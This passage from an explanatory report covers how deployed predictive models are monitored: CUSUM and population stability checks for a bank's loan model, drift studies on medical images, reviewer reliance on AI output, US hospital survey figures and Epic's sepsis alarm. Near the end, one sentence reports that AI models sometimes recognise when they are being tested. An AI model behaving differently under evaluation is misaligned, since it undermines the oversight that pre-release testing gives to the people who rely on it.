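The right limit also depends on the number of loans. The bank expects 4% of its borrowers to default and reviews the model if the observed rate reaches 5%. In a month with 8,000 loans, the standard deviation of the observed rate is about 0.22 percentage points, so the rate will almost never reach 5% by chance. In one district with 500 loans, the standard deviation is 0.88 points, and the rate reaches 5% by chance in about 15% of months, so the limit is too strict there. The limit is too loose for the whole bank, because if the true default rate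 rose to 4.5%, there would be 40 extra defaults a month, but the observed rate would reach 5% in only about one month in fifty.

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds them up. Each month, the bank takes the default figure and subtracts the expected level plus a small allowance. It adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a decision limit. In symbols, the total after month t is

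Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k),

where xₜ is the month's figure, μ the expected level and k the allowance. The allowance is usually half the change that the bank wants to detect. To detect a rise from 4% to 4.5%, it would be 0.25 points. With a decision limit of 1.5 points, the rule could work out like this:

| Month | Default figure (%) | Figure minus 4.25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | −0.15 | 0 |
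| 2 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.35 | 1.60 (alarm) |

No single month reached 5%, so the bank's ordinary limit would have missed the change.

A lower decision limit gives faster warnings but more false alarms. The next table shows this for a region with 1,500 loans a month, where the standard deviation is about half a point. The last column shows results for a simple monthly limit, set to give false alarms as rarely as the CUSUM rule in the same row. The figures are approximate and based on chance variation that is bell-shaped and independent from month to month.

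| CUSUM decision limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 4.5% | The same with a monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 39 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 points | 118 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2.0 points | 335 months | 8 months | 25 months |
| 2.5 points | 930 months | 10 months | 52 months |

CUSUM's advantage grows as the bank tolerates fewer false alarms. A monthly limit detects a sudden jump to 7% or 8% about as fast and is easier to explain, so it makes sense to use both. Real data are messier than this example, and researchers have also tested monitoring methods on medical data.

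### The population stability index

Banks usually use the population stability index (PSI) to spot drift before defaults appear. It measures how much new applicants differ from those in the data used to build the model. The bank divides both groups into bands, for example by debt, and calculates the share of each group in each band. For each band, it subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. The index is the sum over all bands.

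Suppose applicants used to be split evenly between low and high debts, and now 60% have low debts and 40% have high debts. The low-debt band contributes 0.10 × ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.018, and the high-debt band contributes −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022. The index is the sum of the two, 0.04.

By convention, a population stability index below 0.10 calls for no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a higher one may mean that the bank has to rebuild the model. If two bands started out equal, the split would have to reach about 66/34 to cross the lower limit and 74/26 to cross the upper one. Like the four-fifths rule in US hiring, these limits are customary. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, who also named the index. They call the limits arbitrary because Lewis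 did not link them to the number of borrowers or to a shift that a bank could tolerate.

How often the index crosses the rebuild threshold depends heavily on the number of borrowers. Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 borrowers in ten equal bands, with no change in the population, and the index still crossed the threshold 23.6% of the time. Chance alone produces an average index of roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of borrowers, or 9/50 = 0.18 here. With 100 borrowers, the false-alarm rate fell below 1%. With 500 borrowers and a moderate real shift, the index crossed the threshold in only 0.03% of cases. Potgieter and colleagues count this as a failure too, but the true index in that simulation was 0.10, which warrants only an investigation on Lewis's scale.

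With a large sample, an ordinary significance test can flag a change too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, though hardly any bank would care about such a shift.

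Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the change exceeds a tolerance that the bank sets beforehand. This is the right thing to test, but their suggested formula shrinks the tolerance as the number of borrowers grows, so a large bank could again receive warnings about trivial changes. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal bands, the tolerance is about 15 people in a band of 500. It would be better to base the tolerance on how much a shift affects expected defaults.

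No version of the index measures that effect. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a population in which six attributes each shifted by five percentage points, mostly towards higher risk. The average estimated probability of default rose from 9.92% to 10.67%, but the index for each attribute stayed below 0.03. In another simulation, two large shifts nearly cancelled out. A bank watching only the average risk would have missed both, although the index for one of them reached 0.20. The index also became infinite for an attribute that had not really changed, because a few customers appeared in a band that had been empty when the model was built.

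The index can't detect the other kind of drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If interest rates rise and people with the same income and debts default more often, the applicants look the same as before, so the index stays near zero and the change shows up only in repayment data.

### Outcomes that come late or never

The loan model predicts defaults over a year, so the bank can't fully check its predictions for July's loans until the following July. If the bank feeds only complete figures into its CUSUM rule, and the rule takes six months of figures on average to detect a change, the alarm comes about 18 months after the change.

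The bank can get an earlier answer by comparing loans of the same age. Suppose 40% of first-year defaults normally appear within six months. If the bank expects 4% of loans to default within a year, it should see 1.6% after six months. A six-month figure of 2.4% is below the yearly limit of 5%, but it projects to 6% by the end of the year. The bank's October figure of 5.2%, for loans made since July, must have been a projection of this kind, so it could be wrong if borrowers began to default earlier or later than usual.

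A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, just as an employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed. Any test on past loans therefore leaves out the applicants the old model rated riskiest, and a new model might accept some of them.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation to measure how misleading it can be to evaluate a model only on previously accepted borrowers. The estimated share of bad loans among the applicants the model would accept was 1.4% when based on those borrowers, but 21% when based on a representative group. The gap is so large partly because the simulated applicants were very risky, with only about 30% good borrowers.

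The study also used a set of real loans that an online lender had approved at random, which few researchers have. On these data, estimates that ignored refused applicants were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. A method that assigned refused applicants likely outcomes, based on an existing score, and averaged over many random draws reduced the error to 1.3 points. The improvement is substantial, but it comes from a single lender, where several of the authors had worked.

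Such corrections work less well if staff overrule the model for reasons they don't record. If loan officers reject people because of something they noticed in an interview, the refused applicants differ from the accepted ones in ways that aren't recorded in the data. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the corrected estimates became less accurate as such overrides increased, but remained much better than estimates from accepted loans alone. An audit trail is therefore useful for statistics as well as accountability, although an entry such as "upheld, no comment" gives the analyst very little information.

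The most direct solution is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the bank would normally refuse. If it lent to 500 of them and 15% defaulted, it would know their default rate to within about three percentage points. At a loss of €3,000 per default, the experiment would cost about €225,000, minus the interest from those who repaid. Some borrowers would also end up with debts they can't pay, so the bank should keep the loans small and exclude the riskiest applicants. In medicine, withholding treatment at random to check a diagnostic tool would often be unacceptable, so hospitals have to rely on weaker evidence.

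### When a measure becomes a target

A measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to improve the number itself. This is Goodhart's law, and it can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the bank's gate allows a model to wrongly refuse at most 8% of good borrowers in a test with 500 of them. A model whose true rate is 10% has about a 7% chance of passing by luck. If the developers test 20 such versions and the results are independent, there is a nearly 80% chance that at least one passes and is released, though it is no better than the others.

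People can also change what the number measures. A manager under pressure to keep the default rate below 5% could offer struggling borrowers a new repayment schedule after their second missed payment, so that they never miss the third, which would count as a default. The rate would fall, though the bank might eventually lose just as much money. The bank could also meet its target by refusing everyone with an irregular income.

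Saparning argues that separate floors, evidence for every claim and the freedom to change thresholds make such gaming harder. Floors do prevent a company from making up for poor human control with high accuracy. But a company can still try to score just above each of the five floors.

Kaur recommends that developers set the harm categories, sampling method and decision rule before they see the results, and that independent bodies keep some test items secret. Setting the metric in advance stops a company from running ten measurements and reporting the best one. Developers could still try 20 versions against the same metric, so the plan should also limit the number of attempts or require a record of all of them.

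Secret test items usually catch a version that passed by luck. If the bank retests that version on 500 borrowers the developers have never seen, the version again has only a 7% chance of passing. This protection weakens with use because every result gives the developers some information about the hidden items, and after enough attempts they can fit a model to the test without having read it. The independent body therefore has to replace the items from time to time and report as little as possible about each failure.

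Neither measure helps against the manager who reschedules loans, because the metric was fixed in advance and the repayment data are real. To catch that, the bank needs a second metric that is harder to manipulate, such as its eventual losses on the loans made each year, and an auditor who compares the two.

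## Simulations and experiments on monitoring and review

The CUSUM rule, which adds up small deviations until their total crosses a limit, worked well on the bank's invented figures for defaults. To test such rules on real data, researchers usually take records whose correct answers they know, introduce a change on a chosen day and measure how long the rule takes to raise an alarm. Many of these studies use medical images.

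### A trial run at two NHS trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, connected two commercial tools for reading chest X-rays to monitoring software at two large NHS trusts. "Federated" means that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary figures. The team ran 898 stored X-rays through the system at the first trust and 564 at the second, and results took an average of 20 seconds to reach the dashboard. The study shows that the software can run inside a hospital. It doesn't show how quickly or reliably the software detects drift, because the team did not alter the images or the tools.

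The software first checked the images themselves by measuring how far each one was from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust, and most of these had a real flaw, such as a badly positioned patient. But the number of flags is a weak measure of image quality, because the team set the limit slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images. Nearly 10% would have exceeded it even if every image had been excellent.

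The software also kept CUSUM charts of how often each tool reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. For each tool and finding, it used one chart to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result and another to detect a halving. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Four findings set off an alarm, including calcification of the aortic arch, which one tool reported less often than expected. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of charts. If each tool reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four false alarms.

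These results come only from the first trust because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the team had extracted the second trust's data. Keeping the data for six months, the AI Act's minimum for logs, would probably have prevented the loss.

### Detecting the wrong kind of image

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) simulates a hospital that processes 100 images a day for 60 days. At most 1% of the images were of the wrong kind in the first month, and the simulation raised that share on day 31. Each day, the software measured how similar the new images were to its training images and fed the average into a CUSUM rule, which usually has an alarm limit of four standard deviations.

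| Wrong images | Share from day 31 | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CT slices taken in another plane | 3–5% | Two days after the change |
| Other scans among chest X-rays | 2–4% | The same day |
| Children's chest X-rays among adults' | 3–5% | Within a day, but with false alarms before day 31 |

A simple daily limit of three standard deviations took until day 34 to flag the CT slices, and most later days stayed within it.

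Checking images one at a time works less well when the wrong ones are rare. The software recognised 85% of the children's X-rays and correctly passed 85% of the adults'. On a day with four children among 100 patients, it would flag about three children and 14 adults, so roughly four in five flags would be false. Combining evidence over several days makes better use of such a weak signal.

The simulated change was sudden, which made it easier to detect than a gradual change would be, such as a population ageing over five years. The researchers also did not measure whether the added images made a diagnostic tool less accurate.

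### CheXstray's combined score

In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) compared their drift measure with a diagnostic model's accuracy. The measure compares the last 30 days of X-rays with those from a reference year on patients' age and sex, the machine's settings, the content of the images and the model's scores. It then combines the differences into one number, giving more weight to those that had tracked accuracy in earlier data.

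The team tested the measure on 11,509 X-rays that a Spanish hospital took in 2014. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with a disease higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

In one test, the researchers added side views to the input of a model they had trained only on frontal views. AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the combined score, which averages zero in the reference year, fell to about −4. When they removed the frontal views, AUROC fell to about 0.75 and the combined score to about −8.

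A second test replaced the normal X-rays with ones that were difficult for the model, and the combined score again fell along with accuracy. This test favoured that measure because the researchers selected the difficult X-rays by the model's scores, which are also part of the measure, and had used similarly selected images to set the measure's weights.

In the third test, Soin and colleagues added three children's X-rays for every adult one. The combined score fell much more sharply than accuracy. They argue that an alarm would still be right, because regulators do not typically clear such tools for children. Inputs are therefore worth monitoring even when accuracy is stable, because an alarm can show that a hospital is using a tool outside its intended purpose.

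The study set no alarm threshold, so it reports no false-alarm rate or detection time. A hospital that saw the score drop to −2 would have to decide for itself whether to act.

### Why alarms and accuracy can come apart

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. However, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that outcomes are often late, costly or missing. They can also mislead. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis. If its warnings lead doctors to treat patients earlier, more of the high-risk patients survive. Retraining the model on these results could make it underestimate the risk to such patients.

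Hospitals that check only a sample of cases can also miss a fall in accuracy when their patient mix changes, as *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes. Suppose a tool is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and ten women each month because that was once its patient mix. The sample gives an accuracy of about 91%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the sample still gives 91%, although the true figure is 81%. Monitoring the inputs would show that the sample needs to change.

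Methods that use only a model's inputs or outputs don't have to wait for true outcomes, but they can't measure accuracy directly. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested a tumour-detection model on tissue images from five hospitals. Three hospitals served as the reference. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of the other two, which used different scanners.

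| | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift, as a multiple of normal variation (Mahalanobis distance) | About 130 | About 270 |
| Change in AUROC | About −0.25 | About +0.05 |
| Change in the model's average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The images from the fifth hospital differed more from the reference, but the model worked slightly better on them. An alarm based on the size of the shift would have gone off at both hospitals, and more strongly at the fifth, where there was less need for it. Confidence, meaning how far the model's probabilities were from 50%, was a better guide to performance. But all 20 batches from each hospital share the same scanner, so the study effectively has only two cases, and a model's predictions can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

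Whether a shift does harm depends on the model as well as the data. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of tissue images as Guan and Zhou. Its model, trained on the first three hospitals, kept its AUROC at the other two. Guan and Zhou's model had never trained on the collection and did much worse at the fourth hospital, so no measurement of the images alone could have predicted both results.

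The bank's loan model illustrates the reason. Suppose it is wrong about 40% of self-employed applicants and 5% of everyone else. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 5% to 10%, the overall error rate rises from 6.75% to 8.5%, though the applicant pool changes little overall. If instead many more pensioners apply, and the model is accurate for them, the inputs change a lot but accuracy improves. A drift measure that treats all changes alike would give the stronger warning in the harmless case.

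### False alarms on harmless changes

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured how common such false alarms are. They compared 15 existing detection methods with their own on 14 datasets, including data on credit defaults. They set each method to raise an alarm 5% of the time when nothing had changed, and counted a change as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points.

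On the credit data, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, but 9 of the 15 existing methods raised an alarm at least 99% of the time. On a dataset of people's incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, and 12 of the 15 raised an alarm every time. Several methods looked excellent at finding harmful changes because they responded to almost any change.

The new method briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict its original predictions on new data while still answering known cases correctly. If this is easy, the new data probably differ from the old in a way that matters. The method raised no alarms on the income data and did well on most of the harmful changes. On the credit data, it raised a false alarm every time with one model and 24% of the time with another. The main results may also be optimistic, because the researchers chose a setting for each dataset using data they knew had shifted.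 A bank would not have such data in advance, although a fixed setting performed about as well on average.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a method of this kind can't track harm perfectly, because it responds to movement everywhere in the data, while the loss of accuracy depends only on how many cases move into or out of the area where the model makes mistakes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its method will detect harmful changes, but only under certain assumptions about how the data change.

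The opposite error is a fall in accuracy that sets off no alarm. Like the population stability index, a method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues exclude this kind of drift from their method's scope, and Soin and colleagues assume that it does not occur.

Small samples can also hide a change. Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group to simulate changes in the patient population. An alarm went off whenever a statistical test gave a p-value below 0.05. With samples of 4,000 images, the test detected a surplus of men only after the researchers had replaced 40% of the sample with men, and with 500 images it never detected the surplus. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 new X-rays.

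The alarm's sensitivity also varied between patient groups. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to set it off, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. Young patients made up only 6% of the total, so replacing 5% nearly doubled their share. This may partly explain the difference, but inpatients and outpatients showed the reverse pattern. A hospital should therefore test its alarm separately for each group it wants to protect.

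The same study included a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020. The drift test raised an alarm after a delay, while AUROC hardly moved. The stable AUROC did not show that the alarm was simply false or that the model was still adequate. The model reported 14 findings and had no category for the new disease, and the researchers judged its accuracy by labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports.

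### Correcting a model's scores after a scanner change

A new scanner can shift all of a model's scores without changing how it ranks patients, so a cut-off chosen on the old scanner can misclassify patients. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it does not reveal this problem. Roschewitz and colleagues studied it in breast cancer screening. They set the cut-off on one scanner, at the point where the model was equally good at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women, and then applied it to three others.

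The old cut-off worked badly on a scanner in Hungary, where Youden's index (the share of cancers found plus the share of healthy cases cleared, minus one) was only 0.30. The researchers then adjusted the scores without using any diagnoses. They replaced each score from the new scanner with the score at the same percentile on the old one. The index rose to 0.65. It hardly changed on the other two scanners, though the adjustment restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

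Scans of about 250 women from the new scanner were enough for the adjustment to work. In another simulation, a software update suddenly made the images sharper and upset the balance. Refitting the adjustment to the previous two weeks of scans soon restored the balance. The method has no alarm threshold because it corrects the scores continuously.

The adjustment depends on the cancer rate staying about the same. Suppose a tool flags 10% of women, and a clinic begins to receive more high-risk patients. More women should now have high scores, but the adjustment would treat the real rise in cancer as a fault in the scanner and lower the scores until the tool again flagged about 10%.

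Roschewitz and colleagues therefore also recommend monitoring the patient population, and suggest waiting a few days before each correction so that a person can look for other causes. They note that regulators would have to agree to such automatic changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer could describe the changes in a change control plan, which would make the correction rule itself subject to a release gate.

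### How reviewers respond to AI output

FAMOS also tracked whether people came to rely on the AI tools. Four readers at each trust reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months, and accepted or rejected the tool's output for each one. At the first trust, agreement with the tool started at 72% and did not change significantly. At the second, it rose from an estimated 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, based on the team's statistical model.

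This rise in agreement may be automation bias, but it could also be learning. If the tool was right in 85% of cases, the readers had come to rely on it about as much as its accuracy justified, but if it was right in 70%, they were accepting more of its mistakes. Luis and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because the study did not establish which outputs were correct. None of the eight readers crossed the limits on their individual charts, and one at the second trust agreed with the tool less over time.

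The difference between the trusts is also hard to interpret. Readers at the first trust were experienced radiographers who worked in dedicated sessions, while readers at the second were junior doctors who fitted the reviews around clinical duties and on-call shifts. Workload, experience or the choice of X-rays could explain the difference. Readers also had to reject the whole output if they disagreed with a single finding, so a tool that reported more findings would tend to get more rejections.

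A better experiment would include outputs that the researchers know are wrong and randomly assign some readers to work without the tool. It would have to be larger than FAMOS, because if one output in ten were wrong, a reader would encounter only about two errors in a session of 18, too few to reveal a change in behaviour. Luis and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which AI suggestions influenced how radiologists read mammograms.

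The drift studies provide no direct evidence on whether people ignore alarms, which is a different mistake from accepting a wrong output. Luis and colleagues suggest that a small number of alarms could limit alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding when warnings are too frequent, but they did not study what anyone did after an alarm. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can stay accurate and still stop helping patients if clinicians change how they work and its alerts no longer lead to action. Monitoring only the model would miss this, so a hospital should also record how often staff act on an alert.

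The readers in FAMOS knew they were reviewing cases for a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that AI models also sometimes recognise a test. This limits what passing a test before release can prove.

### After an alarm

Simulations usually end when the alarm goes off, but in a hospital someone then has to find the cause. Zamzmi and colleagues stress that their charts can show that something has changed but not what. A sudden rise in children's X-rays could come from a new clinic or a routing error, and an apparent rise could come from a different scanner.

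If a hospital took 100,000 chest X-rays a year and the software flagged the same share as in FAMOS, staff would have about 8,700 images to check. At one minute each, that would take 145 hours, not counting the time to investigate causes or correct faults. None of the drift studies measured this workload. False alarms add to it, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that they can lead organisations to switch systems off.

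It may also be unclear who is responsible for investigating. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, an investigation needs close collaboration between the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians. Suppose a breast screening tool starts to flag more women after a scanner update. The hospital may blame the tool, the tool's developer may blame the scanner, and the scanner's manufacturer may regard the update as routine. Unless a contract or policy names someone to lead the investigation, each can wait for the others to act.

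Hospitals also face pressure to keep the system running. Soin and colleagues say that a hospital should ideally pause a model with significant drift while it checks the model's accuracy. In their simulation a pause had no drawbacks, but in a hospital radiologists would have to take over the model's work. A manager with a long waiting list might reasonably want another week of data before pausing the model, especially if the last three alarms were false. Researchers could study this by introducing a harmless but realistic drift during ordinary shifts, without telling staff the date, and recording who responds, how long it takes and whether anyone is willing to stop the system.

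## Monitoring of AI in hospitals

Many hospitals have used AI in daily care for years, so their experience provides evidence of what happens after an alarm goes off. Some of their AI systems monitor patients, such as by warning a nurse of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals may also monitor the AI system itself, checking whether its warnings are still accurate and whether staff act on them. Researchers have studied the patient alarms much more than these checks, and good results from an alarm don't show that the hospital's checks on it work.

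### What hospitals report

Among US hospitals that used machine learning or other predictive models in 2024, 70.7% checked them for accuracy, 56.9% checked them for bias and 58.1% monitored them after introduction. These figures come from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 and 2024 surveys on information technology, with answers from 2,562 general hospitals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI governance in US hospitals, cites the 58.1% figure.

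The 58% includes only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief on the same survey, reprints the question, which asked what share of its models the hospital had evaluated with its own data. The possible answers were all, most, some, few, none and "don't know". Adding the hospitals that monitored some or a few of their models brings the total to 79%. Another 18% answered "don't know", so only about 3% said that they monitored none.

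The "don't know" answers are also worrying, because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person can't say whether anyone monitors the models, a nurse who notices a strange score may not know whom to tell.

Some hospitals did much less checking than others. The table shows the share of hospitals that carried out each check on all or most of their models in 2024. Critical access hospitals are small and remote, with fewer than 25 beds.

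| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |

A hospital system can pay one team to check a model for all its members, while an independent hospital has to find its own staff. Among independent hospitals, 23% built their own models, compared with 55% of hospitals in systems. Independent hospitals therefore depend more on what vendors tell them, and fewer of them check it.

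The for-profit hospitals' shares for accuracy and bias were identical in both years, which could mean that a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals. That would make the results less impressive than they look, because the survey would contain fewer independent observations than its size suggests.

### What a survey answer can hide

The survey did not ask how often hospitals monitored their models, which thresholds they used or what they did when a model crossed one. A hospital that checks a model's accuracy once a year can give the same answer as one that checks it daily. In interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), most institutions reported ad hoc methods. One clinical informaticist recalled that about five years earlier nobody at a major medical centre had monitored anything, so the first rule was to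 check "once a year at least".

Conteh and colleagues add that most hospitals that monitored their AI lacked continuous drift detection. That may well be true, but they cite Huang and colleagues, who do not report it, and the survey did not ask about it.

Another problem is that 44.7% of hospitals did not complete the survey. These hospitals tended to be smaller and more rural, and fewer of them belonged to a hospital system. Hospitals with these characteristics monitor less. Huang and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but they could not correct for hospitals that did not respond because they had nothing good to report. They also warn that managers may have made their hospitals look better than they were.

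The definition of a "user" also affects the results. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) puts the share that monitored all or most models in the same 2024 survey at 53.3%. This figure probably differs because the analysis includes hospitals whose models were not built into their patient record software. Nearly a third of the hospitals did none of the three checks on most of their models (32.6%).

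All these figures cover only predictive models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that, by 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI and 73% used it to write clinical notes from recordings of consultations. A hospital could monitor all its risk scores without ever checking whether these notes are correct.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

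The best-known field study of a hospital alarm examined a sepsis model from Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic patient records. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and substantially worse than Epic had reported.

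At the usual setting, the model found 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), a later study in two Houston emergency departments. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that it flagged 18% of all patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so in 1,000 stays the model would miss about 47 of 70 cases and flag 180 patients, nearly 160 of whom would not have sepsis.

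Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the University of Michigan research institute IHPI, one of the researchers said that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong by its own definition of sepsis. A hospital comparing two vendors' accuracy figures therefore needs to know how each vendor counted its cases.

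The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so an alarm that relies on the order may give them no new information.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients instead of using the same fixed formula everywhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

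| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off (0–100) at which it finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case that follows within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

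The cut-offs show why a hospital has to set its own. If Michigan copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would find far fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row matters too. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, that removed 30% of cases. The alarm found 60% of the rest, which is only about 42% of all cases.

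The number of alerts also depends on how researchers count them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when each score counted separately. A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces more than 1,300 scores during a two-week stay. If one of them crosses the cut-off before sepsis begins, the stay counts as a success under the first method, however many false alerts came earlier. Under the second method, there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for several hours, which means fewer interruptions for nurses but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

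In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study found that it performed poorly. A local check might have given them a stronger reason to replace it.

### A COVID-19 tool followed for 19 weeks

A model can also lose accuracy before monitoring begins. Conteh and colleagues describe a diagnostic tool for COVID-19 with an AUROC above 0.95 on public datasets. When several hospitals used the tool, its AUROC was only about 0.70 over 19 weeks. When researchers divided the period into quarters, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74.

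Most of the loss in accuracy thus occurred when the tool moved from the laboratory to the ward. A drift alarm that took the first weeks of use as its baseline would probably not have gone off, because the tool performed about equally poorly throughout. A hospital therefore needs to compare the tool's current accuracy with both the accuracy required at the release gate and the tool's own recent results. The variation between quarters is harder to interpret, since a swing from 0.66 to 0.74 could be due to chance if each quarter included few infected patients.

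### What staff do about alarms

At two Duke University hospitals, staff received alerts based on the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The system produced 175,357 alerts, or about four for each of the 42,920 patients treated after its introduction. Some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Amusa and colleagues report that nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and that the alerts had no clear effect on how many patients died or went to intensive care. The confidence interval at the larger, academic hospital ran from a 16% lower risk to a 5% higher one, so a modest benefit remains possible.

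The University of California, San Diego, had a very different experience with a sepsis model called COMPOSER. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Staff promptly acknowledged nearly all of them and usually accepted them. Deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative fall of 17%. The researchers calculated that this amounted to 22 additional survivors in five months.

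The contrast suggests that nurses respond to alerts that are rare and usually worth reading, but the two programmes also differed in their models, patients and training. Some of the fall in deaths might have happened without COMPOSER, because the study compared 145 days of using it with the 705 days before, which included most of 2021 and 2022, when COVID-19 strained hospitals.

An accurate alert is of little use if staff have nothing to offer the patient. Another Duke programme used an Epic model to list patients likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. Case managers could act for only about a quarter of these patients because they lacked resources and clear options for the rest. Lowering the cut-off would have added patients to the list without giving case managers any more ways to help them.

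Wong and colleagues provide a more recent example from four health systems, but they do not report how staff responded to the alerts. They used the 60% setting to compare sites on a common basis. A hospital choosing a threshold for its own nurses needs to know how many alerts they can handle, which depends on staffing as much as on the model.

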